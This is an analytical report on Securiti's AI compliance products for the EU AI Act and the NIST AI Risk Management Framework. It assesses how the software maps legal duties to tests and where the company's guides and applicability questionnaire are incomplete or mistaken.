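# Securiti's compliance tools for the EU AI Act and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

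## What does Securiti sell, and what do the two sets of AI rules require?

Securiti is a data security and privacy software company from San Jose, California. Its software finds and labels sensitive data in an organisation's computer systems, and automates some of the routine work that privacy laws create, such as handling people's requests to see their data. Since 2024 the company has also sold tools for complying with rules on artificial intelligence, and it has repeatedly mentioned two sets of rules when launching them. One is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a binding European law with fines. The other is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is voluntary guidance. Veeam, a maker of backup software, has owned Securiti since December 2025. Most public descriptions of the tools come from these two companies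 or from trade news reports based on their press releases.

### From sensitive data to AI models

Securiti's older business is data security posture management (DSPM). A large company keeps data in many places, and often nobody there can list them all. DSPM software connects to the company's cloud accounts, databases and office applications, scans their contents, and records which files hold data such as card numbers or health records and who can open them. Securiti keeps the results in a graph, a network of linked records. The analyst Zeus Kerravala explains in SiliconANGLE's *Veeam to acquire Securiti for $1.7B+ to accelerate safe AI at scale* (2025) that the graph links files and tables to the users with access, the AI models and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) that can reach them, and the legal requirements that apply.

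Securiti could move into AI compliance easily because a company with such a graph can treat an AI model as one more thing that reads data. Eric Andrews, Securiti's vice president of marketing, gave roughly this explanation to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals. He said customers' first problem was getting an inventory of their AI models, since developers try out new ones and the organisation may not know. His example of a control was keeping AI models away from a database of confidential financial figures. Securiti also already sold to privacy and security staff, and IAPP reported that employers were giving them prominent roles in AI projects.

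Because Securiti's tools grew out of data scanning, they should work best for rules about data. The AI Act also requires a hiring model to be accurate enough and a human to be able to overrule it, and a scan of stored files will not show whether either requirement is met.

Securiti launched its first product for this market, AI Governance, on 7 February 2024. According to SiliconANGLE's *New ‘AI Governance’ solution from Securiti aims to streamline AI model compliance* (2024), the product looked for AI models across public clouds, online applications and private systems, rated their risks, traced the data flowing through each, and put controls on inputs and outputs. Securiti promised help with the AI Act, the NIST framework and more than 20 other regulations.

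Securiti announced Compliance Management eight weeks later, on 2 April 2024. Its press release (Securiti, 2024) listed a library of laws and standards, ready-made automatic compliance tests, assessments in which people add what the tests miss, a chatbot for questions about the rules, and automatic repair of some failures. SiliconANGLE's same-day report, *New compliance solution from Securiti aims to simplify enterprise AI regulation management* (2024), follows the release almost point by point and includes the same quotation from the chief executive. It mentions no customer or outside tester, so it provides no independent evidence that the product works.

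Veeam agreed on 21 October 2025 to buy Securiti for $1.725 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Insight-Owned Veeam to Acquire Securiti AI for $1.7 Billion* (2025) reported that Veeam, owned by the private equity firm Insight Partners, would pay in cash and stock. Veeam (2025) announced the deal's completion on 11 December. About 600 employees joined Veeam, and Rehan Jalil, Securiti's founder and chief executive, became its president of security and AI.

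The price was three times Securiti's last valuation of $575 million. It is hard to tell whether that was also high relative to sales, because Securiti had not published its revenue. Kerravala cites tracking sites that put revenue at $300 million to $400 million a year, but that is half a million dollars or more per employee, which looks high for a venture-funded software company. He explains the purchase by saying that Veeam was preparing to go public and that investors pay more for an "AI security" company than for a backup company. If he is right, Veeam has a reason to emphasize AI governance in its marketing regardless of how much its customers use it.

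On 24 February 2026, Veeam announced Agent Commander, which would detect risky AI agents and undo their mistakes by restoring the affected data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Veeam launches Agent Commander to tackle AI risk and reverse agent mistakes* (2026). It was not yet on sale. Help Net Security's *Veeam Agent Commander unifies AI risk detection, protection, and recovery* reported that it would come in "a future release" of Securiti's software. On 12 May, Veeam (2026) presented the DataAI Command Platform, which combines the two companies' technology. The platform was available immediately, with five of its domains live, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Two of its modules are relevant to AI rules. DataAI Governance blocks access at the data source, so even unknown agents cannot read protected files. DataAI Compliance covers more than 100 regulatory frameworks by Veeam's count, including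 the AI Act and the AI RMF.

In June, Veeam added three agents for privacy teams. *Veeam adds operational privacy, AI governance for the agentic era* (Davison, 2026) reports that one of them, the Assessment Agent, drafts answers for data protection assessments, vendor questionnaires and AI Act conformity assessments. A conformity assessment is the formal check that the maker of a high-risk system must complete before selling it, so this feature comes closest to a legal act. In October, Veeam (2026) added a product that shows which AI agents are interacting with a customer's Microsoft 365 data. The website that hosts Securiti's *DataAI Webinar Series*, a page updated in September 2026, still uses the Securiti name and offers the new platform in its menu.

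### The AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of the internet for facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It permits high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring, and AI in robot-assisted surgery, under strict conditions. The third level carries transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot and can recognise AI-generated images. The fourth level covers all other systems, which the Act leaves largely unregulated. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, with duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

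A system's tier depends mainly on its intended purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, sets out two routes into the high-risk tier. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The second covers sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The level of risk also matters, because Article 6 exempts a listed system from the tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

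The same AI model can fall under different rules depending on what it is used for. An employer that uses it to tidy up meeting notes has almost no duties under the Act. If the employer uses it to rank job applicants, the system is high-risk, and if the employer uses it to read employees' moods from webcam footage, the use is in most cases illegal. Compliance software can scan a cloud account to find out that a model is running and which files it reads, but someone who knows what the model is for has to supply its purpose.

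Duties also depend on a company's role. The Act distinguishes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and it applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarizes providers as developers and deployers as users. The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must manage the system's risks, check the training data, write the technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs.

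Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking applicants, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. A company that thinks of itself as only a user of AI can easily overlook this.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act sets three levels of fines. Prohibited practices carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other obligations, including those for high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect information. Vendors' pages are not always reliable on these figures. IBM's gives the last percentage as 1.5%, which predates the adopted law. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this kind of relief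 to somewhat larger firms.

Those amendments, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the postponement as the most significant change for the majority of businesses. It did not postpone the Act as a whole. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the general application date stayed where it was, on 2 August 2026. The timetable now looks like this:

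| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; the duty to promote AI literacy among staff, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; penalties, except fines for the providers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including the bulk of the transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
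| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products (Annex I) |

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one drawn up at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline, one standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Any vendor that offers tests for the high-risk requirements has therefore had to base most of them on its own reading of the law, and a customer that passes those tests is not legally presumed to comply.

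### The NIST framework

The AI RMF is for voluntary use, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and has no tiers or fines. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after public drafts and workshops. *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) divides the framework's core into four functions, each with categories and subcategories.

For the employer with software that ranks job applicants, *govern* applies throughout and concerns the organisation as a whole: its policies, who answers for its AI, and how staff raise concerns. The other three functions apply to individual systems at particular stages of their life. Under *map*, the employer establishes what the software is for, which people it affects, and how it could go wrong. Under *measure*, the employer tests the software and tracks the results, for example by comparing how often it turns down equally qualified men and women. Under *manage*,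 the employer decides which of these risks to deal with first and whether to fix the software, restrict it or switch it off.

Nobody is legally certified against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), because the law doesn't require it and the framework has no pass mark. NIST wrote it for organisations to adopt "in varying degrees and capacities". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists it as non-binding. A consultant's assessment against the AI RMF, or a software dashboard that shows every subcategory in green, does not have the standing of a conformity assessment under the AI Act. When a vendor offers "compliance" with the AI RMF, this can mean at most that a customer has matched its practices to NIST's list.

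The list is about to change because NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework. It is doing so partly because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is also adding profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular field. It published one for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

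On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. The AI Risk Management Framework has kept its name so far. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which the agency modified the day after the order, still lists the framework under that name. Vendors with a mapping to version 1.0 will have to review it once the revision is out.

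### The sales message

Securiti and Veeam have made much the same case to customers since 2024: the penalties are large, the organisation does not know what AI it is running, and manual compliance cannot keep up.

Securiti's 2026 marketing uses the AI Act's highest penalty figure. Davison's report, which reads like a lightly edited press release, cites fines of "up to 7% of global annual revenue". That is accurate, but only for prohibited practices. A company with a badly documented hiring system faces fines of up to 3%, and not before December 2027. The pitch is better suited to the duties already in force. For example, an inventory could help a company notice that a department has bought an emotion recognition tool.

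When Jalil launched AI Governance, the first danger he named was shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without the organisation's approval or knowledge. Shadow AI came up again at the launch of Agent Commander two years later. The case for an AI inventory also has support from outside the software vendors. The law firm White & Case tells businesses to review their AI inventories for systems that the new prohibitions might cover. The marketing offers weak evidence of how large the problem is. In its May 2026 release, Veeam stated that AI agents outnumber human employees by 82 to 1 and that 97% of them have excessive privileges, but it cited no source for either number.

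Securiti offers automation as an alternative to manual work, which it described in an April 2024 release as "costly, error prone and time-consuming". It gave no figure for how much cost or error the software removes. Davison's report forecasts a cut of roughly 50% in the time needed to launch a form, but these forms are for privacy requests and are unrelated to AI rules. The report also notes that people still have to make the judgement calls.

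### Was Securiti first?

Securiti headlined its April 2024 release "Industry's First Solution To Automate Compliance With EU AI Act and Other Emerging Regulations". If that means the first commercial product for complying with the AI Act, it is wrong. Credo AI, an AI governance software specialist, had launched its *EU AI Act Readiness Pack* about half a year earlier; AIwire (2023) carried the announcement on 11 October 2023. That product gave each of a customer's AI uses a "readiness score" and a checklist of the requirements still to meet. Credo AI also called it the first of its kind. The company added more compliance features after the European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, so Securiti was not the only vendor to respond to the vote.

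IBM is a less clear case. IBM (2023) announced its watsonx.governance software on 14 November 2023, and ITPro's *IBM’s watsonx.governance promises to build trust in generative AI* gives 5 December as the general availability date. Both dates are well before Securiti's launch, but IBM promised to help customers "anticipate compliance" with future AI rules, which is less specific than offering a product for the AI Act.

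Securiti's claim is easiest to defend if it rests on the word "automate". A score and a checklist may depend on what people type into a form, whereas Securiti advertised tests that run by themselves. But Credo AI's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also describes automation, with packs that turn laws, including the AI Act, into standardised assessments and automated reports. It is unclear whether Credo AI offered all of that for the AI Act before April 2024. Without firm launch dates for the corresponding features of two other rivals, OneTrust and Holistic AI, this narrower claim can be neither confirmed nor ruled out.

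It is also unclear what automated compliance with the AI Act could have meant that spring. The EU did not publish the final law until 12 July 2024, more than three months after Securiti's announcement, and there was no harmonised standard to test against.

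## How does the software turn legal duties into controls and tests?

Most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems still have no official standard, so Securiti has to decide which checks correspond to which article. Its course material describes the procedure around these checks, and it publishes a list matching its products to articles of the Act, but neither shows the individual tests.

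### From project to report

Securiti's *AI Compliance Management*, a lesson in the company's online course, describes a five-step procedure. First, the customer creates a project and chooses which cloud accounts, data and AI models it covers. The later steps apply only to what the project covers, so if someone leaves out the HR department's account, the final report can show every control as passed while the customer's riskiest AI system goes unchecked.

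Second, the customer picks frameworks from a built-in library, which includes the AI Act, the AI RMF, Singapore's AI governance framework and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Customers can also add internal rules. Securiti tells customers to work out which laws apply to them, preferably before they deploy anything. The tests therefore depend on the customer's own judgment about which laws apply, perhaps made with the help of Securiti's online questionnaire.

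The third step is automated testing. For example, if only named engineers may change a model's training data, a test could read the permissions on the storage folder and fail if anyone else can write to it. The check is easy to repeat and doesn't require anyone to fill in a form. After a failure, staff can follow repair instructions or let the software make the repair, according to Securiti's *Compliance Management*.

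Some controls are hard to automate, so the fourth step adds attestations. Each control gets an owner, who writes notes and uploads documents as evidence. The software can record who uploaded a file and when, but someone has to read the file to know whether it is evidence for the control. Securiti accepts that technical measures are not enough, and tells companies to define roles and responsibilities as well.

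Finally, the software produces reports in PDF or PowerPoint for executives and auditors. Readers should ask how many of the passes come from tests and how many from colleagues' statements, because a test can check the wrong setting and a statement can be careless or out of date.

### One test, several frameworks

Securiti advertises its tests with the line "Run once and comply with multiple frameworks". The software links laws and frameworks to tests through a common set of controls. Each requirement maps to one or more controls, and each control maps to one or more tests.

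The folder test shows how shared controls could work. Its result is relevant to Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, to MEASURE 2.7, the NIST subcategory on security and resilience, and, if the folder holds personal data, to the GDPR's security rules. With shared controls, one check serves all three frameworks, where three teams might otherwise each inspect the folder and file their own screenshot. A company that adopts a fourth framework needs new tests only for the requirements it adds.

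The work this saves depends on how much the frameworks overlap. When Securiti launched the product, its chief executive argued that data teams work in isolation and unknowingly duplicate each other's work. That is plausible, but the company gave no figure for the saving. The idea is also common in the compliance industry. Wolters Kluwer's *The ultimate multi-framework compliance guide* (2026) recommends the same method, calling it a "common control framework", and promises shorter audits and lower costs.

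Shared controls work less well where two frameworks use the same name for different requirements. According to the Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of common controls, AI frameworks differ in their terms, thresholds and required documents, so a programme built for one probably does not satisfy the others.

NIST's MEASURE 2.11, for example, calls for an organisation to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Article 10 of the AI Act goes further, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider of a high-risk system must look for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, take measures against them, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. A bias report could therefore satisfy MEASURE 2.11 but not Article 10, yet if both requirements are linked to a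 single control called "bias evaluated", both will show as passed. A badly designed test causes the same problem, because its wrong result counts under every framework that uses it.

### Checking the AI Act mapping

Securiti's product page *The EU's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act*, last updated on 6 May 2026, matches twelve products to articles of the Act. The right-hand column below compares each match with the legal text.

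| Product | Articles listed | Fit with the legal text |
|---|---|---|
| AI system discovery | 5, 6, 50, 51 | Partial: finds systems, but their legal status depends on purpose |
| Sensitive data intelligence | 10 | Good on the origin and content of data, weak on whether data are representative |
| AI security and governance | 9 | Partial: Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and rights as well as security |
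| Compliance management | 13, 17 | Partial: mostly instructions and procedures that people must write |
| Policy and notice management | 26(7), 26(11), 50 | Good for notices; marking AI-generated content under 50(2) is an engineering task |
| Data mapping | 6(4), 11, 18 | Partial: data flows are one part of the technical documentation |
| Assessment automation | 16(f), 26(9), 27, 43, 47 | Good for preparing documents; people must reach the conclusions |
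| Data subject rights | 86 | Good for handling requests; the explanation has to come from people who know the system |
| Data breach management | 20, 23(2), 24(4), 26(5), 73 | Weak: the wrong trigger |
| Data security posture management | 9, 10, 15, 55(1)(d) | Good for security |
| Education and training | 4 | Good |
| Vendor assessment | 23(1), 24(1) | Weak: covers companies that import or resell AI |

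The software's controls match the legal duties most closely where the law is about data. Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to know where its training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. A scanner that traces files can help with this. The article also requires the data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, but a scanner can't check this without a description of those people.

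Training is also a good match, especially since the 2026 amendments. Article 4 used to require companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, which a list of completed courses could not prove. It now requires them to take measures to support literacy, and a training log is decent evidence of such measures. Because of this change, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, advises companies to review what they record.

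Some of Securiti's references to specific paragraphs of the Act are outdated or don't fit the tools they are linked to. Securiti cites Article 10(5), which allowed providers to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, but a broader version of that permission has been in Article 4a since July 2026. Securiti also links its AI security product, which includes firewalls for language models, to Article 9(9). That paragraph requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, which a firewall cannot determine. Data mapping is linked to Article 6(4), which requires a provider who thinks a listed system is not high-risk to document the reasons. A diagram of data flows doesn't provide those reasons.

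More than half of the articles in the list impose duties on providers. A company that only uses other firms' AI systems could skip most of them, but the page does not sort the articles by role.

### Data breaches and serious incidents

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities, even if no data leaked. The Act's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

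If a hiring tool marks down applicants who took maternity leave, the discrimination could be a serious incident, but a data breach product would not detect it because no files have been exposed. If a thief copies the applicants' CVs from an unsecured folder, the company has a data breach and must consider its duties under the GDPR, even though the AI system may have worked perfectly.

A breach workflow is more useful once someone has recognised an incident, because software can then collect the facts, find the right authority and track the deadline. The European Commission has published a draft reporting template, which a vendor could build into such a workflow. Recognising the incident is still the hard part. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of an incident vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion.

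The other articles that Securiti lists under this product also impose duties triggered by something other than a breach. Under Article 24(4), for example, a distributor who believes that a system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it, or make sure that someone else in the supply chain does.

### Importers and distributors

Securiti links vendor assessment to the duties of importers and distributors. An importer is an EU company that places on the market an AI system bearing the name of a company from outside the EU. *Article 23* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists what the importer must verify first, including that the provider has completed the conformity assessment and written the technical documentation, and that the system carries the CE mark, by which the provider declares conformity. A distributor passes systems further down the supply chain and, according to *Article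 24* on the same site, must check the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions.

An ordinary customer, such as a French bank that buys an American hiring tool for its own recruiters, is a deployer and not an importer, because it does not supply the tool to anyone else. The importer's list would still make a sensible questionnaire for the bank's purchasing department, but the Act would not require the bank to ask those questions. The match is correct for a consultancy that both resells and uses AI tools. Recital 83 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 24* reproduces, says that a company acting in several roles must fulfil the duties of each.

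### What the mapping leaves out

Securiti's list omits Articles 12, 14, 49, 53 and 72. It also omits several paragraphs of Article 26, which contains most of a deployer's duties.

The absence of logging is surprising. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Software can easily read a retention setting, so the retention duty should be one of the simplest to test.

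The omission of human oversight is more understandable, because a scan can't be used to check whether a junior recruiter dares to overrule a ranking. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the list includes other duties that depend on people, such as training, so a customer might wrongly conclude that oversight needs no attention.

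Article 49 covers registration in an EU database. Most private deployers can ignore it, but a public authority may not use a high-risk system that it finds unregistered, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A provider who relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) must also register the system. Securiti's list cites Article 6(4), which mentions this duty, but omits Article 49, which sets it out.

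The list omits Article 53, which sets the basic duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, but includes Articles 51 and 55, which concern the most capable of those models. Although few of Securiti's customers are likely to make such models, the omission matters because a model developer would find the additional duties in the list without the basic ones.

Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and reviewing information on how a system performs after they have sold it. The results feed into the risk management that Article 9 requires, and deployers contribute by reporting what they see. A provider that followed Securiti's list could prepare well for the sale but have no process for finding out if the system fails in use.

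The list comes from a sales page, so Securiti may well have controls for all of these articles in its library, but the list is not safe to use as a checklist.

### What must companies do "now"?

According to the same page, organisations "must now" identify all their AI systems, classify large language models by risk score, find the sensitive data flowing through the models, and track the data used to train them.

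The claim about risk scores is wrong, because the AI Act has no risk score for language models and doesn't require companies that use a model to classify it. The high-risk tier depends on what a system is for. The Act does separate general-purpose models with "systemic risk" from the rest, but this classification depends mainly on a model's capabilities and concerns its developer. Only providers have duties for general-purpose models, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act 6 Steps to Take Before 2 August 2026* (2025) points out. A score may help a security team decide which model to examine first, but the Act doesn't require one.

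The claims about data are partly true for some companies. Providers of high-risk systems will have to govern their training data, but not before December 2027.

No article of the Act requires every company to list all its AI systems, but Securiti has a good practical argument for doing so. A company must know which systems it has before it can tell whether any are prohibited or high-risk. Securiti's brochure *AI Security & Governance* (2024) makes discovery the first of five stages and regulatory compliance the last. Orrick, which does not sell scanning software, also says companies should map their AI systems and models before determining whether the Act applies to them.

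To be useful for the AI Act, a model inventory needs a line for each use, because one language model may serve twenty purposes in a company and the Act could treat each differently. Employees have to supply much of this information. A scan might find a hosted HR product, for example, but miss a ranking feature in it that runs on the vendor's servers.

### The NIST mapping

Securiti's public material on NIST is much less detailed. In *NIST AI RMF Compliance*, Baig, Ismail and Hasan (2024), who work for Securiti, name the framework's four functions but describe them under general headings such as "control activities" and "communication". They then list eleven steps, from understanding the framework to updating it, most of which would suit any risk programme. They end by stating that Securiti's platform enables organisations to comply, but they don't link any of its features to a function.

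Securiti could have linked its discovery tool, which makes an inventory of an organisation's AI systems, to GOVERN 1.6, which covers mechanisms for making such an inventory. Another vendor is more specific. Aim Security's *Future-Proof Your AI* cites MEASURE 2.7 and Article 15 of the AI Act by number as requirements that its product supports.

Securiti's product presumably contains a finer mapping, because customers select controls and tests for each framework. *Navigating AI Compliance*, a Securiti white paper, covers using the EU AI Act and the NIST framework together. Securiti's public summary describes the paper as helping with aligning to regulations and managing risks, but doesn't mention any subcategory.

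NIST publishes its own comparisons, called crosswalks. The January 2023 crosswalk that includes the AI Act used the draft law and compares broad qualities such as safety and fairness. It does not specify which test satisfies which article, so vendors have had to work that out themselves.

### A constructed example: screening CVs

A private employer in the EU might buy a tool to rank job applicants. If it uses the tool as the maker intended and keeps the maker's name on it, the employer is a deployer. The table sorts the employer's main duties, which apply from December 2027, and one NIST subcategory from each function by the kind of evidence they need.

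| Requirement | Main evidence | What this would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs for six months, Art. 26(6) | Scan | Reading the retention setting, if the employer controls the logs |
| Have an inventory of AI systems, GOVERN 1.6 | Scan | Finding the tool and the applicant data it reads |
| Follow the maker's instructions, Art. 26(1) | Attestation | A statement from the head of recruitment |
| Assign competent overseers, Art. 26(2) | Attestation | Names, training records and written authority to overrule rankings |
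| Tell applicants about the tool, Art. 26(11) | Attestation | The notice, and where applicants see it |
| Define how human oversight works, MAP 3.5 | Attestation | A written procedure |
| Decide whether the tool is high-risk, Art. 6 | Legal judgement | Checking the purpose and the exemptions |
| Use relevant and representative input data, Art. 26(4) | Judgement, partly legal | Comparing the data with the job and the applicants |
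| Suspend the tool or report an incident, Art. 26(5) | Legal judgement | Deciding whether a problem is serious enough |
| Evaluate fairness and bias, MEASURE 2.11 | Judgement, partly legal | Measuring differences and deciding whether they are justified |
| Decide whether to go ahead, MANAGE 1.1 | Judgement, partly legal | Weighing the tool's benefits against its risks |

A scan is the main evidence for only two of the eleven. A company that builds AI systems would get more out of scanning, because it holds the training data and has to secure the model.

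The bias row shows a limit of the software. Suppose the tool shortlists 60 of 400 men and 27 of 300 women, or 15% against 9%. Software can calculate these rates if the employer has recorded the applicants' sex, and it can flag a gap above a set threshold. It cannot determine whether the gap is unlawful, because that depends on what the job requires and whether the tool measures it.

The employer would need more sensitive data to look for racial bias. Article 4a now allows deployers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. A lawyer should decide whether the employer meets those conditions.

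The employer also has to know which duties don't apply to it. Securiti's assessment product covers the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, but that duty falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. This employer would normally be exempt. Article 26(7), on informing workers and their representatives, clearly applies if current staff can seek jobs through the tool. If only outsiders can, the employer needs legal advice.

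### Who answers for a wrong result?

The AI Act imposes these duties on the employer, and buying compliance software does not transfer them to Securiti. If a test wrongly passes the log settings, the authorities can still fine the employer. Whether the employer can recover any of the money depends on its contract.

Software vendors often state in their terms that they do not give legal advice or guarantee compliance. A buyer should check Securiti's contract for these disclaimers and compare them with its marketing, where the company says its solutions, "leveraged properly", "ensure all critical obligations are met".

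## How reliable are Securiti's guides and courses on AI regulation?

Securiti expects customers to work out for themselves which laws apply to them, and publishes a lot of free material to help. The material explains the basic structure of the AI Act reasonably well. But Securiti often leaves old pages online without updating them, and some contain mistakes that could lead a company to overlook a duty or even a ban.

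### What Securiti publishes

Most of the material is in an AI Act hub on Securiti's website. In August 2026 the hub had an introduction, answers to common questions, white papers, infographics, monthly news roundups and 40 pages on individual articles and annexes. The choice of articles is odd. Ten pages cover the bodies that certify AI systems and the authorities that supervise those bodies, which few companies need to read about. There is no page on Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, or on Article 25, under which a deployer can become a provider. The series stops at Article 49, so it leaves out the transparency duties in Article 50, although a separate infographic covers them.

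The article pages are free to read, but readers must fill in a sign-up form to get the white papers, so Securiti learns who is interested in the subject. On the hub, the product page and the questionnaire described below, Securiti invites readers to request a demo.

The named writers are marketing and privacy staff. Anas Baig, a product marketing manager, wrote the questionnaire and the page on prohibited practices with privacy analysts, two of whom hold professional certificates in privacy, one for Asia and one for Europe. Securiti names no lawyer as an author of either page.

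Securiti also runs an online course on AI security and governance, with badges for people who create an account. The lesson *AI Regulatory Landscape* has only two paragraphs and teaches very little about what the AI Act requires. The first paragraph explains that some countries have passed comprehensive AI laws while others prefer rules for single sectors or voluntary guidelines. The second recommends "comprehensive compliance automation tailored to AI" and describes a product that works just like Securiti's. The lesson also states that businesses must comply with AI-specific "regulations and standards", which is wrong for voluntary frameworks such as the AI RMF.

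Securiti also sponsored a session at IAPP, a more prestigious outlet. *The EU AI Act is here* presents five steps for turning compliance with the Act into a business opportunity. The speakers are Kelsey Finch, a lawyer at the cloud data company Snowflake, and Cassandra Maldini, a vice president at Veeam. IAPP discloses the sponsorship with the label "Brought to you by Securiti". Privacy professionals can claim continuing education credit for watching, which gives them a reason to choose a vendor's session they might otherwise skip.

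### What the guides get right

The hub gives all three levels of fines correctly, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms the highest. Securiti's product page lists the four risk tiers correctly. The questionnaire covers all six kinds of organisation that have duties under the Act, from providers and deployers to manufacturers of products that contain AI, and it makes clear that the law can apply to companies outside the EU.

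Some of the practical advice is also sound. Securiti's *From Law To Practice*, a white paper for AI, legal, privacy and security leaders, recommends "no-regret" steps, meaning steps worth taking whatever regulators decide next. They include listing the company's AI systems, sorting them by risk, looking for shadow AI and giving each system an owner. This advice holds whichever deadline applies. Securiti sells software for several of these steps, but a company could start with a spreadsheet.

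### The applicability questionnaire

The questionnaire, *EU AI Act Applicability Assessment & Compliance Checker* by Baig, Qayyum and Khan, matters most because a company may use it to decide whether it needs to read further. It has 12 questions, each followed by an explanation of what the answer means. In the version online on 28 March 2026, several explanations were narrower than the law.

The first question is whether the organisation deals with AI systems, which the questionnaire describes as "exhibiting post-deployment adaptiveness" (changing after release). The Act's definition, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, covers systems that "may" adapt, so a system that never changes after release can still be an AI system. The fifth question limits deployers to organisations that use AI for "commercial activities", but the legal definition includes public authorities and excludes only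 personal, non-professional use.

A public hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first is a deployer under the Act, which lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. But if the software does not learn from new patients, someone filling in the questionnaire for the hospital could reasonably answer no to both questions and conclude that the Act does not apply.

The definition of a provider is also too narrow. The questionnaire mentions organisations that develop AI systems, but the Act also counts those that have a system developed for them. A bank that pays a contractor to build a credit scoring model, and uses it under the bank's own name, is a provider. The bank could easily miss this because the contractor did the programming.

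According to the questionnaire, the Act applies to companies outside the EU only if they "target the EU market". It can also apply to a foreign company if its system's output is used in the EU, as Securiti correctly explains elsewhere on its website.

The tenth question, on the category of the system, has the most serious gap. Its only choices are high-risk systems, general-purpose AI, and general-purpose AI with systemic risk. It leaves out systems with transparency duties and prohibited practices, although the first bans had applied for more than a year by March 2026. A shop with a customer service chatbot would find nothing about its duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026) warns companies not to overlook the transparency rules just because the EU has postponed others.

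The questionnaire also mixes up general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. The Act applies the category of systemic risk to models, but the questionnaire applies it to systems, so a company that builds a product on someone else's large model might think it has the model developer's duties. The examples add to the confusion because they include AlphaStar, a program that plays only one video game.

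Two of the legal references are out of date. The questionnaire cites Article 28 for the rule that turns a deployer or distributor into a provider, and Annex II for the list of product laws. Both numbers come from drafts. In the final Act, the rule is in Article 25 and the product laws are in Annex I, as European Commission guidance confirms. These mistakes are unlikely to do much harm, since a reader who looks up Annex II will find a list of criminal offences and notice the error. Securiti's own hub gives the correct titles for Article 28 and both annexes.

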